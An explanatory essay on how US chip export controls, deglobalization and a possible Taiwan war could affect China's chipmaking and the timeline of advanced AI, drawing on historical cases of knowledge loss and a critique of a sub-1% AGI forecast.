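The Kirin 9030 Pro, designed by Huawei and made by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, was the most advanced chip manufactured in China when it launched. Lee cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which judged that it performed about as well as a three-year-old flagship Android phone and that its architecture was several generations behind the chips of Apple, Samsung and Qualcomm. It is nonetheless a real product that millions of people could buy. Huawei's AI systems still need far more energy than Nvidia's for the same computing power.

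In July 2026 박, citing Reuters, reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai was building about five immersion DUV machines that year and planned about 20 for 2027, for the memory maker CXMT, SMIC and others. Immersion machines put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer patterns than ordinary DUV machines. The company is less than three years old, and people in the industry think the government moved engineers there from firms already under sanctions. If so, the company would be a direct response to the controls.

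Nobody outside China has shown how well the machines work. Their speed, precision and yield (the share of usable chips) are still being tested. Bank of America estimates that even if the company meets its full 2027 target, ASML will lose only 2.4% of its revenue. Jeon Byeong-seo, a South Korean specialist on the Chinese economy, says the project has been public knowledge since 2023 and the machines are far from matching ASML's. But a mediocre machine is worth more to a chipmaker that may lose access to foreign machines than to one that can choose between them.

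The Chinese memory maker CXMT had aimed to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026, but 박 reports forecasts that it will struggle to do so within the next two or three years. If it starts in 2028 or 2029, it will be six or seven years behind the Korean firms, which have sold HBM3 since 2022.

The dispute over EUV is about an even earlier stage. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, October 2026) describes a light-source prototype from the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex. The company says 90% of the prototype's components are Chinese and promises a commercial version by 2029–31. The prototype's reported performance is well below what chip production needs, and a light source is only one part of an EUV machine. Experts Jo consulted doubt that China can build a viable machine within ten years.

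Two of the South Korean experts also suspect a political motive. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks such announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to the pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Ahn says China announced a DUV machine several years ago, but he has yet to hear of its use in mass production. South Korea competes with China in chips, so its experts may lean towards doubt, but Langdao Silex has more reason to exaggerate, since publicity can bring it funding.

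### Why AI models are closer to the frontier than chips

The best Chinese AI models are only some months behind the best American ones. Many are *open-weight*, meaning that the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone can run and modify it. In early December 2026, Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first among open-weight models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Comparisons of released models leave out any that companies keep private, and the gap could be larger in practical work than on public tests.

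That gap is smaller than China's shortage of computing power would suggest. American AI companies spent about ten times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demands of large AI models double every 6 to 10 months. A tenfold difference is about 3.3 doublings, so Chinese developers with a tenth of the computing should be 20 to 33 months behind if they use it equally well. Spending is a poor measure of the computing used to train any one model, but the difference between this estimate and the actual gap is large enough to need an explanation.

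Efficiency can account for part of it. If Chinese engineers needed only a third as much computing for the same result, the expected lag would fall to between 10 and 17 months. Jin and colleagues note that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, built its V3 and R1 models with the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with earlier controls. They also find that after October 2022, Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards ways of running and adapting models with less computing. But efficient methods spread. American companies can also use vLLM, a free program for running AI models that can handle two to four times as many requests on the same hardware.

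Chinese developers also build on research and open-weight models from abroad, which they can download within minutes, unlike the EUV machines a chip factory needs. Jin and colleagues find that Chinese developers use American open models extensively, and that American developers and researchers use Chinese ones. When a company releases an open model, outsiders improve it, and the best modified versions often match or beat the original. This outside work improves small models the most, so it is less help to a company trying to build the most capable model.

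DeepSeek used H800s, American chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China at the time, and other Chinese companies have rented newer American chips abroad. Chinese AI models are therefore a poor guide to what China could do with Chinese chips alone.

To test whether the controls themselves pushed China towards open models, Jin and colleagues looked at *forks*, copies of a software project that developers make so they can modify it. Around major American policy decisions, forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 a week for each project linked to China, or about one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 a week for each project linked to the United States. The difference was largest around the export controls on advanced computing.

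Jin and colleagues claim only an association, although the timing fits the argument that the controls spurred China. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks after the October 2022 controls and did not offer it in China, which gave Chinese developers a separate reason to work with open models. The Chinese government had also been promoting open innovation since 2015. Forks also measure activity rather than progress, since a developer who makes do with a smaller model because computing is scarce may be creative and still fall further behind.

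### What would China have reached without controls?

Supporters of the controls argue that without them, Chinese AI companies would have had much more computing power and been closer to American ones. Critics argue that without them, Chinese chipmakers would have had fewer customers and less reason to hurry, because most buyers would have kept choosing Nvidia. Both claims can be true, since the first is about the chips China uses and the second is about the chips it makes.

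In autumn 2020 Huawei's phone chips were almost level with the best. TSMC made its new Kirin 9000 on the same 5 nm process as Apple's newest phone chip. American rules then stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei, and five years later Huawei's best phone chip was about three years behind the leaders. SMIC, meanwhile, gained Huawei as a customer for its most advanced process and now makes far better chips than it did in 2020.

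SMIC would probably have improved even without the controls. China launched its Made in China 2025 plan, with chips among its priorities, four years before the controls on Huawei, and SMIC could have bought EUV machines, as its foreign rivals did. The controls gave SMIC a customer but took away its best way to make the most advanced chips, and it is hard to say which mattered more. Chinese toolmakers have gained more clearly, because they have taken customers from foreign suppliers.

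The studies of American chip firms cannot show whether the controls slowed China or spurred it, because they measure effects on the sellers. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which the restrictions appear to have spurred substitution and self-reliance in China. But a country can replace more of its imports and still advance more slowly, if the engineers who copy a foreign machine would otherwise have used it to make something new. A study like Juhász's would compare Chinese firms that were strongly affected by the controls with similar firms that were barely affected. It would also need to count losses among chip customers, such as AI companies that trained smaller models.

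The H200 episode complicates the critics' case. In 2026 the United States was willing to sell China a much better chip, but Beijing kept most H200s out. Like Napoleon's France, China was now protecting its own industry from imports. If it continues to, lifting the controls would not take customers away from Chinese chipmakers, and keeping the controls does little more to spur them. The critics can answer that Beijing became so protective because it had learned from the controls not to rely on American suppliers. That seems plausible, but it also means that relaxing the controls later may not undo the effect.

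If the controls immediately set China's available chips back by three years but then made its pace 25% faster, China would regain a quarter of a year every year. It would take 12 years, counting from October 2022, to reach the point where it would have been without controls, which means 2034. If its pace rose by only 10%, it would take 30 years. China therefore comes out ahead only if the spur is both strong and lasting. The French mills, which had much simpler machines to copy, took decades to build up their industry.

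So far the evidence suggests that the controls have slowed improvement in the chips China can use, while helping some of its suppliers grow. China has fallen behind less in AI models, and not all of that is due to the controls, since American companies also have far more money to spend on computing.

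## When other countries decline instead of closing their doors

Chinese chipmakers lack EUV machines because other governments forbid the sale. A country with open borders could face the same shortage if war, debt or ageing ruined the foreign firms and laboratories it relied on, as the geopolitical writer Peter Zeihan forecasts for much of the world. It would still be free to read foreign research, buy foreign equipment and recruit foreign specialists, but the supply of all three would shrink.

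### Fewer ideas, suppliers and customers

Foreign research would probably decline over decades instead of stopping at once. In the earlier example, a country has 30% of the world's research effort, and its effort grows by 4% a year. Suppose that research elsewhere shrinks by 5% a year, halving about every 14 years, and that all its results still reach the country. With the same idea production function (*a* = 1), the country needs the following times.

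| Years of joint progress | Years needed if foreign ideas stop at once | Years needed if foreign research shrinks by 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.3 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 40.7 | 32.0 |
| 40 | 66.3 | 62.9 |

A gradual decline in other countries does little harm in the first decade, but the delay eventually approaches the same 30 years. Unlike a sudden embargo, a gradual decline gives the country time to train more of its own researchers.

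When a foreign toolmaker goes bankrupt, the surviving country can no longer get new machines from it, even by smuggling. But the country can buy the toolmaker's equipment and drawings and hire its engineers, all of which an embargo would forbid. It would have to do so before the engineers retired or found other work. TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that moving production takes years even when the company that knows how to do it is in charge.

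Losing customers to economic decline also does more damage than losing them to an embargo. If China stops buying American chips, Korean or European firms make many of those sales instead and spend some of the money on research. If Chinese buyers become too poor to buy chips, nobody gets those sales, and research shrinks everywhere.

### What refugee chemists did for American patents

Scientists leave countries in trouble, and the surviving country can take them in. The best-measured case began in April 1933, when the new Nazi government dismissed Jewish civil servants, including university professors. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) traced 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities. Of these, 93 had lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of the 93 went on to work in the United States.

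The 535 chemists held US patents in 166 of the patent office's technical classes. The émigrés had patents in 60 of these, and the other 106 served as a comparison. Moser and colleagues counted patents by American inventors, excluding the émigrés' own.

| Patents by US inventors, per class and year | Before 1933 | From 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 classes with émigré patents | 149 | 287 |
| 106 other classes | 218 | 249 |

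After adjusting for the age of each field and other influences, they put the gain at 75 patents per class and year, or 31%.

Moser and colleagues checked whether the émigrés had simply picked fields that were about to grow. They used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, since nobody had chosen those with a later career in America in mind. The estimate rose to 71%, possibly because prejudice kept émigrés out of the most promising work. The chemical company DuPont, for example, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg for looking too Jewish.

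An extra 75 patents in each of 60 classes comes to 4,500 a year, although this counts some patents more than once. Twenty-six professors can hardly have caused the whole increase. The estimate probably includes the effects of a much larger migration, since about 2,400 academics were among the refugees and younger German chemists worked in the same fields as the professors. Many of the yearly effects also lose statistical significance once the analysis allows for each field's earlier trend, so the estimate is less certain than it looks.

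The increase came from Americans who were new to the émigrés' fields. Most had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Americans who already worked in those fields did not become more productive.

### When newcomers compete for the same jobs

Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from the West for decades when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In the late 1980s they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran identified 1,051 mathematicians who emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. These 336 published an average of 27 papers between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for American mathematicians.

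Borjas and Doran scored 29,392 American mathematicians by how closely their earlier fields matched Soviet ones. After 1992, those whose fields matched perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than those whose fields were unrelated. Over 17 years that adds up to 2.2 papers, or about a third of the average American mathematician's output. They also wrote fewer highly cited papers, and the young ones were much more likely to stop publishing.

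New ideas did reach American mathematicians, and the share of their citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked every American who might know the answer before a Soviet visitor turned out to know the relevant work. But the number of jobs hardly grew. Unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12% in 1991. Harvard asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all of them refused. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the ones Americans no longer wrote, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence of a large increase in the total number of papers.

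Established American researchers did not become more productive on average in either case. The difference was that chemistry had room for new people, probably because companies were hiring, while mathematics departments had a nearly fixed number of posts. A surviving country should therefore expect to gain much more from foreign scientists if it also pays for new jobs.

### Is the gain one-off?

A single wave of refugees can affect research for decades. American patenting in the émigré chemists' fields was furthest ahead in the 1950s and early 1960s, when many of the émigrés were near retirement or already retired. By then, their American co-inventors were carrying on the work, along with people who had later co-invented with those Americans.

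If the country with 30% of world research recruits a tenth of all foreign researchers on the day foreign research stops, its share rises to 37%. Progress that would have taken ten years jointly then takes 21 years instead of 24, and the maximum delay falls from 30 years to 25. The country keeps this gain only if the newcomers train successors, because ruined universities abroad will not train more researchers to recruit.

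Another part of the gain is temporary. When two groups have worked separately, each can solve some of the other's old problems, but only once. *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, a modelling study of contact between populations, finds that combining separate bodies of knowledge produces new inventions, but that the effects of rare migration may not last.

### Can an isolated population go backwards?

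The calculations above assume that a country keeps everything it already knows. Tasmania is the best-known case where people may have lost knowledge. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the Tasmanians had lost skills their ancestors had. At one site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

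In Henrich's model, *N* people learn a skill, and each copies the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical learner ends up worse than the teacher by an amount α. Results vary, though, and β measures how widely. By luck or experiment, a few learners may do better than the teacher. With more learners, the best one is likely to be further above the typical result, on average by β(0.577 + ln *N*). The next generation copies that person, so each generation

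change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill declines if the number of learners, *N*, is below e^(α/β − 0.577). This critical number is about 616 for a skill with α/β = 7 and about 4,550 for a harder skill with α/β = 9.

| Number of learners | Change per generation, α/β = 7 | Change per generation, α/β = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1.1β | −3.1β |
| 616 | 0 | −2.0β |
| 800 | +0.3β | −1.7β |
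| 5,000 | +2.1β | +0.1β |

Tasmania had about 4,000 people, but Henrich puts *N*, the number of learners, at 800 to 1,000, because men and women learned different skills and he excludes children. If the link to Australia had given the Tasmanians a pool of 5,000 learners, losing that link would have made the harder skill decline while the easier one kept improving. This would fit the archaeological record, in which some stone tools became finer as bone tools disappeared.

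Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, replies that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for what they did, and that people drop skills when they change how they get food. Henrich's original paper compares the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar climate and also hunted seals and birds, but had bows, nets and sewn canoes. The comparison weakens the argument that a cold coast made such tools useless, though it cannot rule out other local reasons for abandoning the tools.

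The model's account of learning has drawn more criticism. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, point out that in small societies most people learn from their parents. If everyone learns from their parents, or copies whatever is most common, the link between population and skill disappears. People can also make up for the loss of a gifted teacher by practising more. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, had already answered a similar objection from Read. If a small proportion of learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent, the critical population stays the same, but skill changes more slowly. That result assumes copying a parent causes no loss of skill on average.

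Tests on other groups give mixed results. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 farming and herding peoples and found that larger ones had more varied and complex tools. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which paper-plane designs improved over the generations when each participant learned from one predecessor, but not when participants learned from two or four. Having more planes to study may have overloaded their memory. The same article cites a review that disputes the Tasmanian decline, because the islanders went on making stone tools, clothes and canoes that were more complex than the lost bone tools.

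Michael Kremer, who also described the O-ring process, compared isolated regions on a larger scale in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He argues that more people produce more ideas, and that better technology lets the land feed more people, so a large region should pull ahead of a small one. The rising seas that isolated Tasmania also separated the Americas from Eurasia and Africa. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which matches their order of size. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the population had died out. Five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. The larger isolated regions also progressed more slowly rather than losing technology, since people in the Americas developed farming and cities on their own.

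*N* counts the people learning one skill, so even a literate country of 300 million people may not be above the critical number for every skill. A modern country may have only a few dozen people who can polish a particular kind of mirror, fewer than the Tasmanians who could make a bone tool. But the mirror makers have drawings, measurements and test equipment, which should make α much smaller, and an employer can hire more trainees when skills run short. Nobody has established α and β for modern trades, so we can't apply the figure of 616 to them. A large country is unlikely to decline as broadly as Tasmania may have done, but it could lose particular processes that few people know.

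### Know-how that had to be relearned

Nuclear weapons designers are one such small group. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that much of what designers know is tacit. If design stopped and nobody trained a new generation, nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented", because building them again would be partly like inventing them afresh, although a later team would know that a bomb can work. MacKenzie and Spinardi recall in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The work ended up needing several thousand staff.

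The United States has already had to relearn part of this work. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76 warhead, which American submarines carry. The government made it in the 1980s and needed more in the 2000s to refurbish the warheads, but according to The Herald, the old plant had been demolished in the 1990s. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, reported that the nuclear weapons agency "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". Fox News quotes the report as explaining that the agency had kept few records and almost all the experts had retired or left.

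The Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* (2009) that engineers had tried several times over a number of years to reproduce Fogbank and failed. The refurbishment fell more than a year behind, and the GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, blames bad management and denies that the case shows a general loss of expertise. Bad management and lost expertise can both be to blame, since good managers would have kept better records and trained replacements before the experts left. The agency eventually solved the problem with help from other nuclear sites and private companies, and says the new material is at least as good as the old.

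The United States had made Fogbank before and still had a large nuclear industry to draw on. A country that had always imported a material would have neither advantage when its foreign supplier closed. Learning the process would be cheapest while the supplier's staff were still at work.

### When population falls everywhere

Other countries can also decline because their populations shrink. Jones (2022) notes in *The End of Economic Growth?* that women in rich countries have fewer than two children on average, too few to keep the population steady without immigration. In standard models, economic growth eventually stops and living standards level off as the population shrinks towards zero, because fewer and fewer people are left to find new ideas.

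In the idea production function, progress depends on total researcher-years, and a shrinking workforce can supply only a limited number. If research effort falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to 100 years of work at today's level, and half of that comes in the first 69 years.

How much progress this allows depends on *b*, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. In the earlier comparison, the technology with *b* = 2, which was improving by 2% a year, would level off at 2.2 times its starting performance. The one with *b* = 0.2, which was improving by 20% a year, would reach about 3,000 times. Living standards could therefore almost stop rising while some technologies still had a lot of room to improve.

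If world research shrank by 1% a year, the total amount ever done would be finite. One country could exceed that total on its own if its research effort kept growing. A country that started with 30% of world research and increased its effort by 1% a year would do so after about 147 years.

Sustaining that growth would be hard. The country could move more people into research, but only until it ran out of suitable candidates. It could also recruit abroad, but if every other country is shrinking, the supply of migrants will eventually shrink too. Higher birth rates would take more than 20 years to produce any researchers. Jones finds that even the best policy can end in stagnation if governments adopt it too late.

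AI is another possible solution. If it took over researchers' work, research effort could grow while the population fell, as long as the country could keep getting the chips and electricity to run the AI.

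## The argument that advanced AI needs world trade

AI could keep research going while populations shrink, but it runs on chips that no single country can make alone. Some people therefore think advanced AI is decades away. They expect war or ageing to break up world trade, and no country could then make leading-edge chips. They also believe advanced AI needs far more of these chips than exist today. If trade breaks down before enough chips are made, nobody could build advanced AI until the chip industry was rebuilt.

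### Zeihan's forecast

Peter Zeihan is the usual source for the claim that trade will break down. He gave his reasons in *The End of the World As We Know It* (2022), an interview with the investment firm William Blair. After the Second World War, the US Navy protected every country's shipping in return for support against the Soviet Union. Zeihan thinks Americans have lost interest in paying for this since the Cold War ended. He also doubts that the navy could still do it, because he estimates that the job would take about 800 destroyers and the United States has 70. Large generations in rich countries are also retiring and moving their savings out of stocks and bonds, which leaves less money for new factories just when countries need to make more at home.

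Zeihan argues in *The Revolution in Military Affairs* that advanced chips are especially vulnerable because about 9,000 companies help to make them, and roughly half of those make one product for one customer. If a few of them closed, nobody could make the chips. He thinks rebuilding the supply chain would take at least 15 to 20 years, which makes military AI "a problem for the 2050s". In 2025, after OpenAI released its GPT-5 model, Zeihan predicted a "technological regression" that would begin within a decade. As the chips in data centres wore out, people would lose access to AI on their phones, and only the few governments and companies with their own data centres would still have it.

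*Dueling Lines*, an essay on an internet forum, combines this forecast with predictions that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can, may be only a few years away. Its central claim is that if "deglobalization arrives first, we won't achieve AGI", perhaps not even this century. If AGI comes first, it could replace the missing young workers and hold the world economy together. The writer doesn't know which will come first, and complains that AI forecasters rarely consider falling birth rates and that people who worry about birth rates rarely expect AI to help in time.

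### How Zeihan's earlier forecasts have fared

In 2022 Zeihan said the links between economies were already breaking down, but the DHL index of trade and other international flows was still close to its record in 2025. He also predicted malnutrition for about a billion people starting at the end of 2022. That prediction is hard to assess because hundreds of millions of people were already short of food and he gave no baseline.

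In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Ready for Mass Application*, apparently from 2024, Zeihan said that engineers were still designing the first chips made specifically for AI and that mass production would not start until 2029 or 2030. But Google had already developed four generations of such chips by 2023. In 2026, Google, Amazon and Meta were all moving their own AI chips to TSMC's 3 nm process, and demand for it exceeded TSMC's capacity, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*.

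Zeihan has done better on ageing. China had long claimed a birth rate of about 1.7 children per woman, but its 2020 census showed 1.3, as a reader pointed out in a discussion of one of Zeihan's books on Astral Codex Ten. However, a child born in 2020 will not start work until about 2040, so low birth rates now cannot cause a shortage of engineers in the next decade. Retirements could, although chipmaking needs few people. TSMC has about 73,000 employees, according to Yadav and Reason's study of a possible invasion of Taiwan for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, while Taiwan has about 23 million people. An ageing country that cared enough about its chip industry could probably keep it staffed.

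Nobody can yet check Zeihan's forecast that chipmaking will collapse, because the predicted date hasn't arrived. His estimate of the time needed to rebuild grew from 10–15 years in the earlier video to 15–20 in the later one, and he doesn't explain how he calculates it.

### Would chipmaking stop or move?

Zeihan is right that no country can make leading-edge chips alone. But if about 4,500 companies are each the only source of something essential, and 1% of them close in an ordinary year, chipmakers lose 45 sole suppliers a year. Chipmaking has continued, so customers must usually be able to rescue or replace a failing supplier. Zeihan describes how ASML absorbs small suppliers when their owners retire. Replacing many suppliers at once during a war would be much harder.

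The argument also depends on trade breaking down among allies. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States supply most of what a chip factory needs, and they could go on trading with one another after a break with China, although they would have a serious gap in their supply of rare earths. Chips and many of their parts are light and valuable enough to travel by air, so they depend less on safe shipping routes than grain or oil does. However, Japan and South Korea import most of their fuel by ship.

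One reply to *Dueling Lines* predicts that chipmaking will relocate to safer places such as Ohio, which Zeihan himself has singled out as attracting investment. But the reply allows a couple of decades for the adjustment, so it disputes the permanence of the loss more than the delay. Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs* also warns that Arizona could take years or even decades to copy Taiwan's network of suppliers.

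How much chip production can move before trade breaks down depends on how sudden the breakdown is. TSMC is building its American factories with Taiwanese engineers, Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, which it can get because trade is still open. A slow decline in trade would allow more factories to be built this way, while a sudden one would leave the new factories short of inputs.

### How long the installed chips would last

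If production stopped, the world would still have the chips already in data centres. Zeihan says these typically last three to six years, but gives no source. Even on his figures, total computing power would fall slowly at first, because the industry has grown so fast that most of its computing power comes from recent chips. For example, if each year's chips added twice as much computing power as the previous year's, and every chip failed at exactly the same age, the first chips to fail would be the ones that add the least.

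| Years after the last new chips | Computing power left if chips last 3 years | If chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | 57% | 95% |
| 3 | 0% | 89% |
| 4 | 0% | 76% |
| 5 | 0% | 51% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

Chips fail at different ages. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, about half would still work after six or seven years, and a fifth after 15. Technicians could also use parts from broken machines to repair others. Data-centre owners now have a reason to retire working chips, because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but that reason disappears if nobody can buy newer ones. Three to six years may therefore be a fair guide to how long companies use a chip now, but it is probably too short for a world without replacements.

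### Doing more with the same chips

AI companies currently lack chips more than anything else. According to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that the shortage is in chips, not electricity. A halt in production would slow AI progress but not stop it.

Developers could use existing chips for longer. A data centre that trains a model in three months could put 12 times as much computing into one model by running for three years. Governments could also pool the chips of rival companies, and factories outside Taiwan could keep making older kinds of chip. Yadav and Reason estimate that training a leading model on older chips would cost at most 10 to 20 times as much, which a government might pay.

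Better algorithms also let developers get more from the same hardware. Forecasters often credit algorithms with about half of past progress in AI. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an early essay on chip factories as a weak point of computing, Gwern argues that slower hardware would mainly hold back brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain, and would have less effect on AI that comes from better software and mathematics. But researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms, so a fixed stock of chips would probably slow progress in algorithms too.

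### Losing Taiwan's factories

A war over Taiwan would be the strongest test of the argument, because it could remove the world's main source of AI chips in a few days. Published estimates of the damage differ widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, mentions an estimate from a report that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and one from a 2022 newsletter discussion that world chip production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

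The two figures measure different things. The first is how long rivals would take to match TSMC's technology, which they could do while making far fewer chips. The post does not give the assumptions behind this 20-month estimate, but it is plausible only if Samsung and Intel can keep their factories running and get the machines and materials they need.

The 15-year estimate instead assumes that war or an embargo destroys Taiwan's whole chip industry, including suppliers of materials that factories in South Korea and the United States cannot do without, so those factories stop too. New factories take about three years to build, and without Taiwan's engineers they take much longer to produce a good share of usable chips. An industry official who took part in the discussion thought this would set the world back at least a decade.

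The longer estimate has become less plausible since 2022. Nobody could make a 4 nm chip in the early 2000s, while TSMC now makes them in Arizona and Intel makes its most advanced processors there. World production could fall back to the early-2000s level only if missing inputs stopped nearly all such factories for years. But 20 months is too short for the quantity of chips to recover. If Taiwan made 90% of the best AI chips and a war stopped its production, the rest of the world would need 6.6 years to restore the old total, assuming its output doubled every two years. If Taiwan's share had already dropped to 70%, recovery would take 3.5 years, so each factory that opens elsewhere before a war could shorten the recovery considerably.

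In *Annexation of Taiwan*, Collins and Erickson (2024) expect a Chinese takeover to disrupt technology supply chains for years, with economic losses that could match those of the Second World War. Older chips could replace some of the lost ones but would use far more electricity. In an exercise described in RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, most players didn't know how much time and money it would take to replace Taiwan's supply.

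### Would the United States or China have more computing power?

In a war over Taiwan, the United States would probably have more computing power than China at first, because it starts with many more chips. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that it might keep much of this advantage, since China also relies on chips from Taiwan, including Nvidia's. The US government would almost certainly stop chip sales to China and crack down harder on smuggling. The United States would also still have TSMC's Arizona factory and Intel.

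Others argue that the United States has more to lose than China because it buys far more Taiwanese chips. If each country had to rely on its own factories, their supplies of new chips could be similar. China's factories would probably keep working unless they were bombed, though their chips are well behind TSMC's.

The answer also depends on how long chips last. Suppose the United States starts with ten units of computing power and China with one, and China then makes one more unit a year than the United States does. If no chips wear out, China catches up after nine years. If all the original chips fail within six years, China is ahead by then. If the two countries make equal amounts, the American lead lasts only as long as the original chips do. To stay ahead however long chips last, the United States has to make more than China.

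China would gain little from capturing TSMC's factories. Yadav and Reason point out that the machines need constant attention from skilled staff, and that engineers could disable them or leave. China would also need parts and service from ASML. China might gain more from a negotiated settlement. *Taiwan war timelines* warns that Beijing could use a blockade to win access to Taiwan's chips or looser export controls, especially if American leaders did not yet realise how valuable the chips were.

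### A forecast below 1%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a forecasting essay contest, lists war as one of ten hurdles to transformative AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They estimated the chance of clearing each hurdle, assuming the earlier ones were cleared, and multiplied the results.

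| Hurdle | Chance of clearing it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Cost below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
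| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 0.4% |

The 70% chance that war doesn't delay transformative AGI past the deadline comes from a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would cause that delay. Their main concern is an invasion of Taiwan. But war, pandemics and depression together reduce the forecast only from about 0.7% to 0.4%. Because the forecast would be below 1% even without these events, it lends little support to the claim that AI depends on trade surviving.

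The multiplication is valid if each probability assumes success at all the earlier hurdles, which is hard to do by intuition. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI needs little computing power. In that case, it has a 32% chance of being cheap enough and an 80% chance of getting enough chips. If it needs more, it has no chance of being cheap enough and a 12% chance of getting enough chips. The overall chances are 16% for cost and 46% for chips, as in the table, and multiplying them gives 7.4%. The correct answer is 16% times 80%, or 12.8%, because whenever AGI is cheap enough, the chance of enough chips is 80%. A commenter in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a forum discussion of the paper, raised this objection about the same two hurdles. The reply was that the 46% already allows for the connection and would otherwise have been much lower.

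Success at one hurdle can also make up for failure at another, as when very efficient software runs on expensive hardware. A long comment on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* compares the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by multiplying the chances that each number is. If each has an even chance, multiplying gives 3%, but the true answer is 50%, because a high number can offset a low one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do let software and hardware offset each other within their cost estimate, as the commenter later acknowledged. But they let AI that is excellent at research make up for missing robots only by raising the odds that somebody invents them.

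The estimate also has a timing problem. If AI has cleared the first five hurdles by 2043, transformative AGI exists and no war can have derailed it, so the later percentages make sense only if the first five describe what would happen without a disaster. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also raise the odds of war, arguing that AGI would frighten rival governments, but such a war would start late, when less work remained. They advise readers who expect AGI within 5 or 10 years to substantially lower their estimate of the risk of derailment. They put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%, because most wars would delay it without preventing it.

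The forecast already looks too low, even though its 2043 deadline is still 17 years away. By late 2026, AI agents can complete many programming jobs that would take an experienced engineer a day or longer, and AI has proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on a fairly cautious panel expects AI to beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) expects this by 2047. Both dates assume it happens this century. Medians so close to 2043 imply a chance well above 1% that AI reaches the milestone by then. But the milestone leaves out physical work, and robots still need to improve a lot. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) adds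 that AI models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, such as running a shop.

### Which would come first?

Forecasters put the probability of a conflict over Taiwan high enough to matter. The table gives figures from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Manifold, a prediction market. The Manifold figures come from *Taiwan war timelines*.

| Date of forecast | Source | Event | Probability |
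|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Metaculus | Invasion by 2030 | 29% |
| May 2023 | Metaculus | Invasion by 2035 | 40% |
| May 2023 | Metaculus | Blockade by 2035 | 45% |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Manifold | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 22% |
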